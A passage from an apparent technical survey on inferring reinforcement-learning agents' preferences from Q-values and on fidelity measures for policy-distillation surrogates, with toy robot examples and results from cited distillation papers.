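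Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most earlier methods aimed to reproduce behaviour in the given environments, not to generalise to new tasks. Most policy distillation has the same limitation. A surrogate that agrees with the agent on every action in one building is compatible with every reward that would have produced the same actions there.

### A vase in the way

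A ranking can sometimes reveal a difference without a new environment. Suppose a robot finds a vase in its path. It can go around the vase, wait for someone to move it or drive through it. Here are the Q-values of two such robots:

| Robot | Go around | Wait | Drive through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Careless | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Both robots go around the vase, so their action agreement is perfect. Their value-weighted agreement is also perfect, because neither robot's choice is a mistake under the other's values. But if a crate blocks the way around, the careful robot waits and the careless one drives through the vase.

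The two robots' rankings differ even before anyone moves a crate. The careful robot ranks waiting second and the careless one ranks driving through second, so Kendall's τ between the rankings is one third. If the designers intended breakages to be a last resort, they could see from the ranking that the careless robot has misaligned preferences, even though it has never broken anything.

Predicting what happens after the crate arrives requires the further assumption that the crate doesn't change the other two values. This is reasonable if waiting is worth 6 because someone usually comes to move the vase. But if waiting is worth 6 because the robot can still go around a moment later, a permanent crate would make waiting worthless, and the careful robot would drive through the vase, since 1 is better than 0. Q-values and the rankings that come from them depend on what an agent expects to happen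 as well as on what it wants.

### Adding gambles to the ranking

A ranking doesn't show how much better one action is than another. The careful robot assigns a value of 10 to going around, 6 to waiting and 1 to driving through, while an impatient robot assigns them 10, 2 and 1. Both robots rank the actions in the same order, so their ranking agreement is perfect.

The two robots choose differently between a guaranteed wait and a gamble with a 50 percent chance of the best outcome and a 50 percent chance of the worst. Both value the gamble at 5.5. The careful robot values waiting at 6, so it waits, while the impatient one takes the gamble and accepts an even chance of smashing the vase. Designers would want to know whether a robot would take such a risk, and an ordinary ranking can't show it.

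Varying the odds reveals the exact difference. A robot is indifferent between waiting and a gamble with probability $p$ of the best outcome when

$$10p + 1(1-p) = Q(\text{wait}).$$

$p$ is 5/9 for the careful robot and 1/9 for the impatient one. These numbers are the values of waiting on a scale where the worst action is 0 and the best is 1. A ranking that includes enough gambles therefore determines all the Q-values in a state except for their zero point and unit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general version of this result in their work on expected utility.

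Amin and Singh used the same idea to recover a whole reward function, assuming that the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each time. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards for that state, so ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of the full range. A single environment can offer this choice in every state at once, so the method needs few environments even when there are many states.

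This procedure assumes that the agent acts optimally in each new environment. A DQN that had never seen these gambles would apply estimates from its old environment, so its choices would reflect its training more than what it would prefer if it understood the offer. If the DQN's Q-values are accurate, though, the observer can calculate the robot's preference without running the experiment, because an action that led half the time to the consequences of going around and half the time to those of driving through would have the average of their Q-values. An observer who has only a person's choices has to offer the gambles, though people, like language models, can at least answer in words.

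### Values that differ when preferences don't

An agent's choices between gambles can't reveal the zero point or unit of its Q-values, because neither affects those choices. Value error still counts differences in both. The zero point is the subtler problem, because it can differ from state to state.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied bonuses that designers add to the reward to help an agent learn, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. A careless bonus can change what the agent learns to do. If the delivery robot earned a bonus for every step towards the dock, it might drive back and forth to collect more of them. To avoid this, designers can give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and define the new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as

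$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential shaping*. If the potential is higher near the dock, the robot gains reward by approaching and loses at least as much by going back.

Shaping has a simple effect on the return. Over a run through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

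Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. (The potential must be zero in states where a run ends.) The sum depends only on the starting state, so every action there loses the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

At the delivery robot's junction, the Q-values were 8.1 for the corridor, 7.45 for the courtyard and −5 for the stairs. A potential of 5 at the junction lowers them to 3.1, 2.45 and −10. The value error between the two versions is 5, half the reward for a delivery, though both robots would make the same choice between any two actions or gambles at the junction. The state value also drops by 5, so the advantages are still 0, −0.65 and −13.1. A comparison of preferences should therefore use advantages, put on a common scale in case the units differ.

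Such an offset can also come from how the Q-values were initialized. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that gets none but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. Both make the same updates throughout training and, under a broad range of policies, behave indistinguishably, but their Q-values still differ by the potential in every state.

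This is a reason to be careful with trees that have values in their leaves. Comparing actions within one leaf is safe, but comparing values across leaves may not be. Suppose the junction is worth 8.1 and a lift lobby is worth 7. Subtracting potentials of 5 and 1 changes these values to 3.1 and 6, so the lobby now looks better even though the robot's choices are the same. Shaping also changes the rewards for travelling between the two places, which exactly offsets this change.

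### What a perfect record leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which changes to a reward would leave each of several kinds of record unchanged, assuming unlimited data and a known environment. The table gives the results most relevant to surrogates.

| Perfect record | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
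|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| Softmax policy with a known temperature, or advantages | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next states without changing the average |
| Q-values | Moving reward between possible next states without changing the average |

An optimal policy reveals by far the least about an agent's preferences. Someone could assign any value to each state, give the best actions exactly enough reward to produce that value, and make every other action worse by any amount. For a robot that goes around the vase, driving through it could be worth 9 or −1,000. Even this result assumes that the agent sometimes takes each action that ties for best. Otherwise, an action it never takes might be as good as the one it does take, and a reward of zero everywhere becomes possible again.

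A softmax policy reveals a great deal about an agent's preferences, because its probabilities determine the differences between Q-values. A ranking of the actions in every state reveals less than the softmax policy but more than the optimal policy.

An agent's occasional mistakes can make a record of its choices more informative. If the agent errs more often when two courses of action have similar returns, an observer who sees it choose between them many times can infer the size of the difference from the error rate. Perfect choices would reveal only which is better. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this inference depends on knowing exactly how the errors arise.

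The last row of the table matters when the environment changes. Suppose one delivery robot gets no reward for entering the courtyard, while a second gets 4 if it finds the gate open and −4 if it finds it locked. The gate is open half the time, so both robots get an average reward of zero and have identical Q-values at the junction. If the gate then stays locked for good, entering the courtyard is worth 5.9 to the first robot and 1.9 to the second.

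Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an action's consequences change in a new environment, then for any value we choose, some reward function fits the old Q-values perfectly and gives that action that average reward in the new environment. So even perfect Q-values from one environment don't guarantee anything about a different one. The theorem requires rewards that depend on which state comes next. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the Q-values determine it completely.

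*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how to narrow down an entropy-regularised agent's reward without its Q-values, by observing the agent pursue that reward under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. A trained agent would generally have to be trained again to provide these observations.

### Calculating the reward from Q-values

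When the reward depends only on the state and action, the calculation takes one line. The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, then

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where the average is over the possible next states $s'$. This is the Bellman equation, and rearranging it gives

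$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The corridor's Q-value at the junction is 8.1, and the best Q-value one step later is 9, so the reward for the first step is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, as it should be. On the final step, the Q-value is 10 and nothing follows, so the reward is 10. For an agent that doesn't always take the highest-valued action, the observer replaces the best next Q-value with the average Q-value under the agent's action probabilities.

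The result is a reward for each state and action, but it doesn't identify what earned the reward. In the training building, a reward of 10 for the final step could be for reaching the dock or for reaching the green door. To tell which, the observer still needs Q-values from states where the dock and the green door are in different places.

The observer also has to know where each action leads, and the Q-values have to be correct, which a DQN's estimates generally aren't. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation on sampled states, but the network uses the same weights for every state, so an update that improves the estimates for some states can worsen them for others. Estimates for states the agent rarely visits and actions it rarely tries get little correction.

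The formula doesn't show when the estimates are wrong, because any set of numbers used as Q-values produces some reward for which those numbers are exactly correct. A small percentage error in the Q-values can also produce an error larger than the reward itself. If each Q-value is off by up to ε, the calculated reward can be off by up to (1 + γ)ε. For example, if an agent earns 0.1 on every step and γ is 0.99, its Q-values are about 10. An error of 2 percent in the Q-values could then make the calculated reward wrong by about 0.4, which is about four times the true reward.

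Surrogates make this worse. For example, a tree might put two consecutive corridor states, whose true best values are 8.1 and 9, in the same leaf and give both a value of 8.55. Each value is off by only 0.45, but the calculated reward for driving from one state to the other is 8.55 − 0.9 × 8.55, or about 0.86. The real reward is zero, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the robot has a preference for corridors.

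Yet some of these errors are what the observer is looking for. If the green door is moved away from the dock, the robot's network might still estimate 10 for going through the door, which ends the run. The formula then gives a reward of 10 for the green door, while the designers' reward is zero. If the network had satisfied the Bellman equation for the designers' reward everywhere, including in buildings it had never seen, it would have had the right values and headed for the dock. In a DQN, both a learned wrong goal and ordinary estimation error therefore make the calculated reward differ from the designers' reward. A consistent value of 10 at green doors in many buildings would be good evidence of a goal, but scattered differences probably wouldn't be. In actor-critic agents, the critic may also disagree with the actor, so the calculated reward may have little to do with what the agent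 does.

### Wrong preferences or mistakes

Nearly all of these inferences assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that the observer knows how it goes wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They wrote about people, but the argument applies to any agent.

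They split an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner could simply ignore the reward. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because the same argument applies to its complete policy, including what it does when someone blocks a route or offers it a gamble.

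Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and found that three absurd explanations are always close to the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing and follows its policy by rote.
- The agent wants only to take whatever action its policy prescribes, and does so.
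- The agent wants to avoid the actions its policy prescribes, and always does the opposite of what it wants.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a program for the policy. Sensible explanations also have absurd opposites that fit the same behavior. A robot that goes around the vase might want to keep it whole and plan well, but it could just as well want to smash the vase and always pick the worst action for that goal. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to choose between the two explanations.

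Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting examples, that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details.

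The conjecture seems to be the weakest part of the argument. If people act by combining desires with imperfect planning, a sensible account of a person could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce that person's behaviour. The argument may also prove too much. A law stating only that the whole history of the universe happens would be barely longer than the shortest program for that history, but few people would conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of physics.

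These objections don't help with the reversed robot, which is about as simple as the sensible one whether or not the conjecture is true. The comparison with physics is also imperfect. All the competing accounts of the robot predict the same behaviour, so an observer who only wants predictions can use any of them. The choice matters to someone who wants to know what the robot prefers. Very little extra information would exclude the three absurd explanations and the reversals, but slightly less absurd ones would take their place, and it isn't clear how much more information would be needed to exclude those.

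Armstrong and Mindermann still think it's possible to infer preferences. People do it all the time and often agree with one another, so they must share assumptions about what others tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and inference can work well with suitable ones. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), an economics paper, proves that if a person's choices follow some preference within an assumed class, the preferences that fit the choices converge on the true one as the number of choices grows. If the person makes mistakes, their choices may not fit any preference in the class exactly, but a suitable estimate still converges under further assumptions.

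Examining an agent's internal reasoning can also help reveal its preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, and Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, but for different reasons. If we could read her reasoning as a program, we could see whether she calls because she expects to win or because she expects to lose, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest.

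Observers know more about the inner workings of a DQN than about Alice's. Its programmers wrote the step that takes the action with the highest estimate, which rules out the robot that does the opposite of what its own estimates favour. But observers still can't tell from this step where those estimates come from. The careless robot's value of 9 for driving through the vase might mean that it has no preference against breaking things, or that it misidentifies the vase in its camera image as a shadow. A surrogate that copied all the Q-values perfectly would include the 9 in either case, so it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

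To find out which it is, someone could test the robot with brighter lights or a more conspicuous vase. If the value of driving through falls, the robot was probably making a mistake. If it stays at 9, it becomes more likely that the robot is indifferent to breakages. Even this test makes the normative assumption that better lighting should correct the robot's mistakes without changing what it wants.

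## Fidelity measures in published policy distillation work

Most published surrogates copy only actions, so researchers usually score them by the actions they take and the return they earn. A few papers also compare Q-values. In the formulas below, $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the test states and $a_i$ is the agent's action in state $s_i$. A hat marks the surrogate's version, so $\hat a_i$ is the surrogate's action in $s_i$.

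### Comparing actions

Action agreement is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used it for teams of simulated drones that capture targets and send one another messages. They distilled each drone's network into a tree from 100,000 recorded decisions and tested the tree on 20,000 others. The trees matched the networks 97.9 percent of the time when their inputs were hand-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw observations as inputs, the figure was 78.2 percent.

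A run lasts up to 200 steps, so a tree that matches its network in 97.9 percent of steps would still disagree with it about four times in a full-length run. The disagreements may also cluster in unusual situations. On average, a leaf's action matched the network's in 94 percent of the test states that reached that leaf. If this average counts every leaf equally, the leaves that few states reach must be less reliable than those that many states reach.

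Farooq and Iqbal wanted the trees so they could calculate the probability of collisions and other events with automated tools. To show that the results applied to the networks, they also ran the networks instead of relying on agreement. The networks' safety figures differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points.

That extra check was sensible, because surrogates with the same action agreement can behave very differently. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, distilled agents that play StarCraft II, a war game, and called their own method FIPE. These are their results for a battle in which the agent controls eight marines:

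| Surrogate | Action agreement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, trained with VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, trained with DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, trained with FIPE | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, trained with FIPE | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, trained with FIPE | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The VIPER tree and the support vector machine are within half a point of each other on agreement with the agent, but one almost never wins and the other wins nearly four battles in five. They must disagree with the agent in different states, or their disagreements must differ in how much they affect the chance of winning.

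Liu and colleagues argue that methods such as VIPER pursue return and neglect consistency with the agent. FIPE therefore subtracts a penalty from the return whenever the surrogate's action probabilities differ from the agent's. In an easier battle with three marines, the results fit their argument because VIPER's tree won as often as DAgger's but agreed with the agent less (66.0 percent versus 71.7 percent). With eight marines, VIPER's tree also disagreed with the agent but had no advantage in return.

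### Ties

When two actions are equally good, a surrogate can lose points for choosing the other one. Bishop and Gallagher (2020), in *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this on an eight-by-eight frozen lake, where going down and going right from the top left corner are equally short ways to the goal. Let $B(s)$ be the set of best actions in a state and $\hat B(s)$ the set that the learned model rates best. Their score is the share of states in which the two sets overlap:

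$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[B(s_i)\cap\hat B(s_i)\neq\varnothing\big].$$

Bishop and Gallagher compared their model with the optimal policy, but the same formula works with an agent's Q-values. A surrogate that gives every action the same value scores 100 percent under this formula, because it rates every action best and the sets always overlap. Measuring the share of $\hat B(s)$ that lies in $B(s)$ avoids this problem, because that share is the chance of a correct choice when the surrogate breaks ties at random.

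A neural network's Q-values are almost never exactly equal, so a tie rule for a trained agent needs a margin, such as accepting any action whose Q-value is within 0.3 of the best. The strict score is still worth reporting because an agent may break its ties the same way every time.

### Common actions and chance

Suppose the delivery robot drives straight in 90 of 100 test states and turns in the other 10. A surrogate that always drives straight has 90 percent agreement without having learned anything about when the robot turns. Another surrogate that matches the robot in 82 of the 90 states where it drives straight and 8 of the 10 where it turns also has 90 percent agreement.

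Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers often use to compare two people's judgements, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the surrogate took each action as often as it does now, but in randomly chosen states. For the surrogate that never turns, $p_e$ is 0.9, so κ is 0. The other surrogate drives straight on in 84 states and turns in 16, so $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772, and κ is about 0.56.

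A simpler correction is to calculate agreement separately for each of the agent's actions and average the results. The surrogate that never turns then scores 50 percent, and the other scores about 86 percent. A paper should at least report how often the agent takes its most common action. Random guessing is too low a baseline, since it would score only 50 percent here and the useless surrogate that never turns scores 90 percent on plain agreement.

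Neither correction makes a test informative if the agent always takes the same action, as one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* did. If the surrogate always takes that action too, κ is undefined (zero divided by zero), which seems right for such a test.

### Continuous actions

A surrogate will almost never output exactly the same steering angle as the agent. One option is to count a match when the two actions are within a tolerance δ of each other, though the score then depends heavily on δ. Researchers more often use the mean squared error or

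$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the agent's average action. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The formula therefore includes a baseline that plain action agreement lacks.

In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict when an agent will fail by using a surrogate that imitates both the agent and its surroundings. They report an $R^2$ of 0.82 for an agent that parks a car, 0.79 for one that keeps a humanoid robot upright and 0.64 for one that steers a car using camera images.

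$R^2$ also depends on how much the agent's actions vary in the test. With a mean squared error of 0.1, $R^2$ is 0.5 if the actions have a variance of 0.2 and 0.9 if they have a variance of 1. Adding emergencies to the test can therefore raise the score even if the surrogate is no more accurate.

Squared error can also be lowest for an action the agent would never take. If the agent swerves 30 degrees left around an obstacle in half of the states covered by a tree's leaf and 30 degrees right in the other half, the prediction with the smallest squared error is to drive straight into the obstacle.

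### Comparing probabilities

When an agent gives a probability for every action, a surrogate can match those too. The *log-likelihood* is the average of $\log\hat\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate's probability for the action the agent took. It requires only a record of the agent's actions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence requires the agent's probabilities as well:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

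The KL divergence between the agent's and the surrogate's action probabilities is zero when the probabilities are identical. A tree that assigns one action to each leaf does badly on both KL divergence and log-likelihood, because it gives every other action a probability of zero. A single disagreement with the agent then makes the log-likelihood minus infinity.

KL divergence is a poor guide to how a surrogate ranks bad actions. In the earlier state, actions A, B and C have Q-values of 10.0, 9.8 and 2.0, and a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 55, 45 and 0.02 percent. A surrogate that swaps the probabilities of A and B has a divergence of 0.020. One that raises C to 1 percent and shrinks the others in proportion has a lower divergence, 0.009, even though it implies that C is worth about 6 instead of 2. If we reverse the formula and average over the surrogate's probabilities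 instead of the agent's, the swap still scores 0.020 but the error about C scores 0.030. The reversed version seems better for studying an agent's attitude to actions it rarely takes.

### Comparing Q-values and rankings

Kontogiannis and Vouros (2023), in *XDQN*, reported both value error and action agreement, which few papers do. Their agents decide how many minutes to delay flights on the ground, from 0 to 10, so that no part of Spanish airspace gets too crowded. The surrogate estimates the Q-value of each delay using a long sequence of trees. For each action $a$, they calculated the mean absolute error

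$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\hat Q(s_i,a)-Q(s_i,a)\big|.$$

Squaring the differences instead would give large errors more weight.

The surrogates' Q-value errors ranged from 0.24 to 2.12, which Kontogiannis and Vouros considered small because the Q-values were around 200. But the surrogates still chose a different delay from the agent 9 to 18 percent of the time. For choosing an action, the size of the errors relative to the action gap matters more than their size relative to the Q-values. For example, the error averaged over the 11 actions was almost the same on two of the three days studied, at 1.19 and 1.18. Yet agreement was 81.9 percent on one day and 90.9 percent on the other, a twofold difference in how often the surrogates disagreed with the agent.

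However, they had a good reason to care about absolute values. They trained the agent's network and the surrogate together, and the network learned from the surrogate's Q-values. Large errors in those values could have ruined the agent, even if the order of the actions had stayed the same.

In *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, Chen, Wang and Li (2026) trained models to predict the outcome of each of several possible first actions in simulated bodies such as a robot arm. They then subtracted the average over the actions from every prediction, which removed the part of the error that can't affect a choice. On this measure, a model that predicts no difference between actions has an error of 1. A conventional model of the arm had an error of 1.04 and picked the best of five actions 26 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. A model trained directly on the differences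 had an error of 0.04 and picked the best action 96 percent of the time.

They scored these models against simulated returns, not against an agent, but their formulas also work with an agent's Q-values. One of them is *normalised regret*, which measures how much a model's choices lose:

$$\frac{\operatorname{average}\big[\max_a Q(s,a)-Q(s,\hat a)\big]}{\operatorname{standard\ deviation}\big[Q(s,a)\big]}.$$

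One model chose the best action for the arm 63 percent of the time and had a regret of 0.019. Another chose the best action for a simulated cheetah 64 percent of the time and had a regret of 0.054. The two models made mistakes about equally often, but the second model's regret was nearly three times as high.

The standard deviation in this formula is taken over all states, which can hide serious mistakes. If some states are worth far more than others while the actions within each state differ little in value, even a surrogate that always picks the worst action will have small regret. Dividing each loss by the range of Q-values in its own state prevents this, but makes trivial choices count as much as important ones.

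For whole rankings, the formula for Kendall's τ is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions, and $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs in the same and opposite orders. With the 11 possible flight delays, there are 55 pairs. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (τ + 1)/2. A random ranking has an average τ of 0, so the score needs no further correction for chance. It does need a rule for near-ties, since a pair in the wrong order costs the same whether the two Q-values are 0.01 apart or 10 apart. Leaving out pairs whose Q-values are closer than some margin would help.

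Chen and colleagues came close to measuring this. They centred and rescaled the action values in each state and compared them with the true ones. The correlation was 0.99 for their own model of the arm and 0.24 for the conventional one. They point out that a model can choose the right action and still badly distort the order of the rest.

### Comparing whole runs

The usual measure of performance is the surrogate's return as a share of the agent's. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled agents into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and used return to decide how far to prune them. Their most successful method tries removing the least visited branches first and keeps a cut only if the return stays above a set limit.

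In a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90 percent of the agent's return. The tree with 116 leaves earned 52 percent, less than the 78 percent earned by the tree with 32 leaves. The returns varied widely between runs, so some of this may be noise. In the ordinary version of LunarLander, the unpruned tree averaged a return of 233 and its agent only 149, so this is another surrogate that describes its agent poorly because it plays much better.

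This way of pruning could easily remove evidence of a wrong goal. A tree copied from the robot that heads for green doors might have a branch for the rare buildings where the green door and the dock are in different places. Few runs reach that branch, and the robot delivers nothing in those buildings anyway, so cutting it barely changes the return. Ringer and Tokic do record every cut, so a reader could check what the method removed.

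A ratio of returns can also be misleading when rewards are negative. On a pendulum swing-up task, their agent averaged −174 and the tree −207. The tree did worse, but dividing its return by the agent's gives 119 percent. Subtracting the return of random behaviour from both numbers before dividing avoids this. Another option is the absolute difference between the returns, which Bewley calls *similarity of value*. Unlike the ratio, it penalises a surrogate for beating the agent.

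*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* describes a case that neither measure would detect. The agent and its tree both balanced a pole for all 1,000 steps of every test run, earning one point per step, so their returns were identical. But the agent applied small, smooth forces and held the pole nearly still, while the tree kept reversing the force and rocked the pole from side to side. On a real machine, the tree's behaviour would cause more wear. The paper therefore also measures how often the force changes direction and how far the pole tilts.

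Comparing how often the agent and the surrogate take each action in each state would detect such a difference. If ρ(s, a) is the agent's share of time spent in state $s$ taking action $a$, Bewley suggests measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\rho\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\rho+\hat\rho).$$

The measure is 0 when the surrogate and the agent behave identically and log 2 when they have nothing in common. A perfect score guarantees the same return and the same actions, at least in the states they visit. But simple surrogates rarely come close to one, and Bewley warns that a partial improvement on this measure may not improve either agreement or return.

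Liu and colleagues also averaged action agreement and rescaled return into a single score. Zhou and Bewley objected to this kind of compromise, since a middling score could come from a faithful copy of an agent that performs poorly or an unfaithful copy that earns a high return.

| Measure | What it compares | Access needed | What it leaves out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | Chosen actions | Agent's actions | Cost of mistakes; order of the other actions | Farooq and Iqbal; Kontogiannis and Vouros; Liu and colleagues |
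| Tie-tolerant agreement | Sets of best actions | Q-values | How the agent breaks ties | Bishop and Gallagher, against the optimal policy |
| Squared action error, R² | Continuous actions | Agent's actions | Cost of mistakes | Xu and colleagues; *Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* |
| Likelihood, KL divergence | Action probabilities | Agent's actions; for KL, its probabilities | How good the state is; most detail about unlikely actions | Liu and colleagues train with a related penalty |
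| Q-value error | Q-values | Q-values | Whether errors change the order | Kontogiannis and Vouros |
| Normalised regret | Value lost by the surrogate's choices | Q-values | Order of the actions it doesn't choose | Chen and colleagues, against a simulator |
| Kendall's τ, pairwise order | Order of all actions | Q-values or probabilities | Size of the differences | None of these papers, for actions |
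| Ratio of returns | Total reward | Runs of both | How each earned it | Ringer and Tokic |
| Difference in visited states and actions | Time spent on each state and action | Runs of both | States that neither visits | Bewley, as a proposal |

### Which states to test

The sources of test states that Bewley distinguishes measure different aspects of fidelity. States from the agent's own runs show how well the surrogate predicts the agent's ordinary behaviour. States from the surrogate's runs show whether it still resembles the agent after its own mistakes have led it somewhere new, provided that researchers can query the agent there. In a small environment, researchers can test every state, as Bishop and Gallagher did, but this gives a state the agent never enters as much weight as one it visits on every run.

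*Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* shows one way to reach unusual states while keeping the agent in control. Random noise disturbed the agent's actions and nearly toppled the pole, so the training data include the agent's recoveries. Researchers could collect test states the same way.

The surrogate's and the agent's actions must be compared in the same state. Bewley criticises a comparison of two car-following controllers that matched their actions by time step. The two cars may have been in different situations at that point, so different actions don't show that the controllers disagree. Consecutive states in a run are also very similar, so a random split can put near-copies of the training states in the test set. Holding out whole runs for testing is safer.

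The answers must also come from the finished agent. Xu and colleagues had logs of failures from when their agents were still learning. When they reran the same situations with the final agents, the result changed in 2 percent of situations for parking, 8 percent for the humanoid and 10 percent for the car on the road.

States picked to test a particular question need a separate score. Suppose 50 of 20,000 test states have a green door that doesn't lead to the dock. A surrogate that gets all 50 wrong loses only 0.25 percentage points of overall agreement, much less than the 1.2-point margin Farooq and Iqbal give for their trees.

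### What researchers want the scores for

Saulières's survey classifies papers by what they explain and how, so it doesn't show how often researchers use each fidelity measure. But a surrogate's form limits which measures researchers can use. Nearly all the trees in the survey have actions in their leaves, so they have no Q-values to compare. Of the five distillation papers discussed here (Farooq and Iqbal, Kontogiannis and Vouros, Liu and colleagues, Ringer and Tokic, and the pole-balancing researchers), four compare actions, four measure return or success at the task, one compares Q-values, and none compares full rankings. The sample is small, but it is consistent with the survey.

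Their reasons for choosing these measures are mostly practical. Farooq and Iqbal need trees that resemble the networks closely enough for safety calculations to carry over. Ringer and Tokic want small trees that still perform well. Liu and colleagues come closer to the concerns of someone studying an agent, arguing that an explanation fails whenever the surrogate acts differently from the agent. None of them gives detecting a wrong goal as a reason. Bewley comes closest, saying that a surrogate should reveal the agent's "flaws, biases and sources of instability", but he doesn't say which measure would reveal a wrong goal.

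Xu and colleagues use their surrogate to look for faults. They argue that it only has to rank the agent's failures near the top, not match the agent closely, because a simulator then checks each candidate situation. Their results support this. The surrogate matched actions worst for the car with a camera, yet its advantage was largest there, with 12.2 new failures in 50 attempts against 6.8 for the best competing method.

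The argument depends on the simulator, since checking a false alarm takes only one simulated run. Someone who reads a tree to learn an agent's goal has no such check unless they test the agent. A failure here also means a crash, a fall or a missed parking space, and a list of failures doesn't show whether the agent has the wrong goal or pursues the right one badly.

One test did change the goal, by asking the agent to park in spaces that hadn't been targets in the surrogate's training data. A useful score is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random failure above a random success. Guessing would score 50 percent. The surrogate scored 82 percent in familiar parking situations and 81 percent when the car started from unfamiliar positions, but only 63 percent with unfamiliar target spaces.

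## Distillation experiments that score one copy in several ways

Researchers choose a surrogate's training target (what it learns from) separately from the measure they use to score it. For example, they can train a tree on an agent's Q-values and then measure its action agreement. Some experiments compare training targets to find out which produces the best copy. Others compare measures to find out whether a copy that scores well on one also scores well on the rest. In several of the best-known experiments, the copies were neural networks, which nobody could read as an explanation, but the results are still relevant to the choice of what to copy.

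### Copying Atari agents

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) reports an early comparison of training targets for copying DQN agents that played Atari games. The researchers recorded the screen images and the agent's Q-values for every action during play, then trained new networks of the same size on these records. One copy learned only which action had the highest Q-value. Another learned the Q-values, by minimising squared error. A third learned action probabilities, which the researchers calculated by applying a softmax to the Q-values at a very low temperature (0.01).

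The table gives each copy's score as a share of the agent's. Every test game started from a position that a human expert had reached, so a copy couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

| Game | Trained on best action | Trained on Q-values | Trained on softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 77.6% | 33.9% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 101.4% | 99.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.9% | 94.4% | 100.9% |
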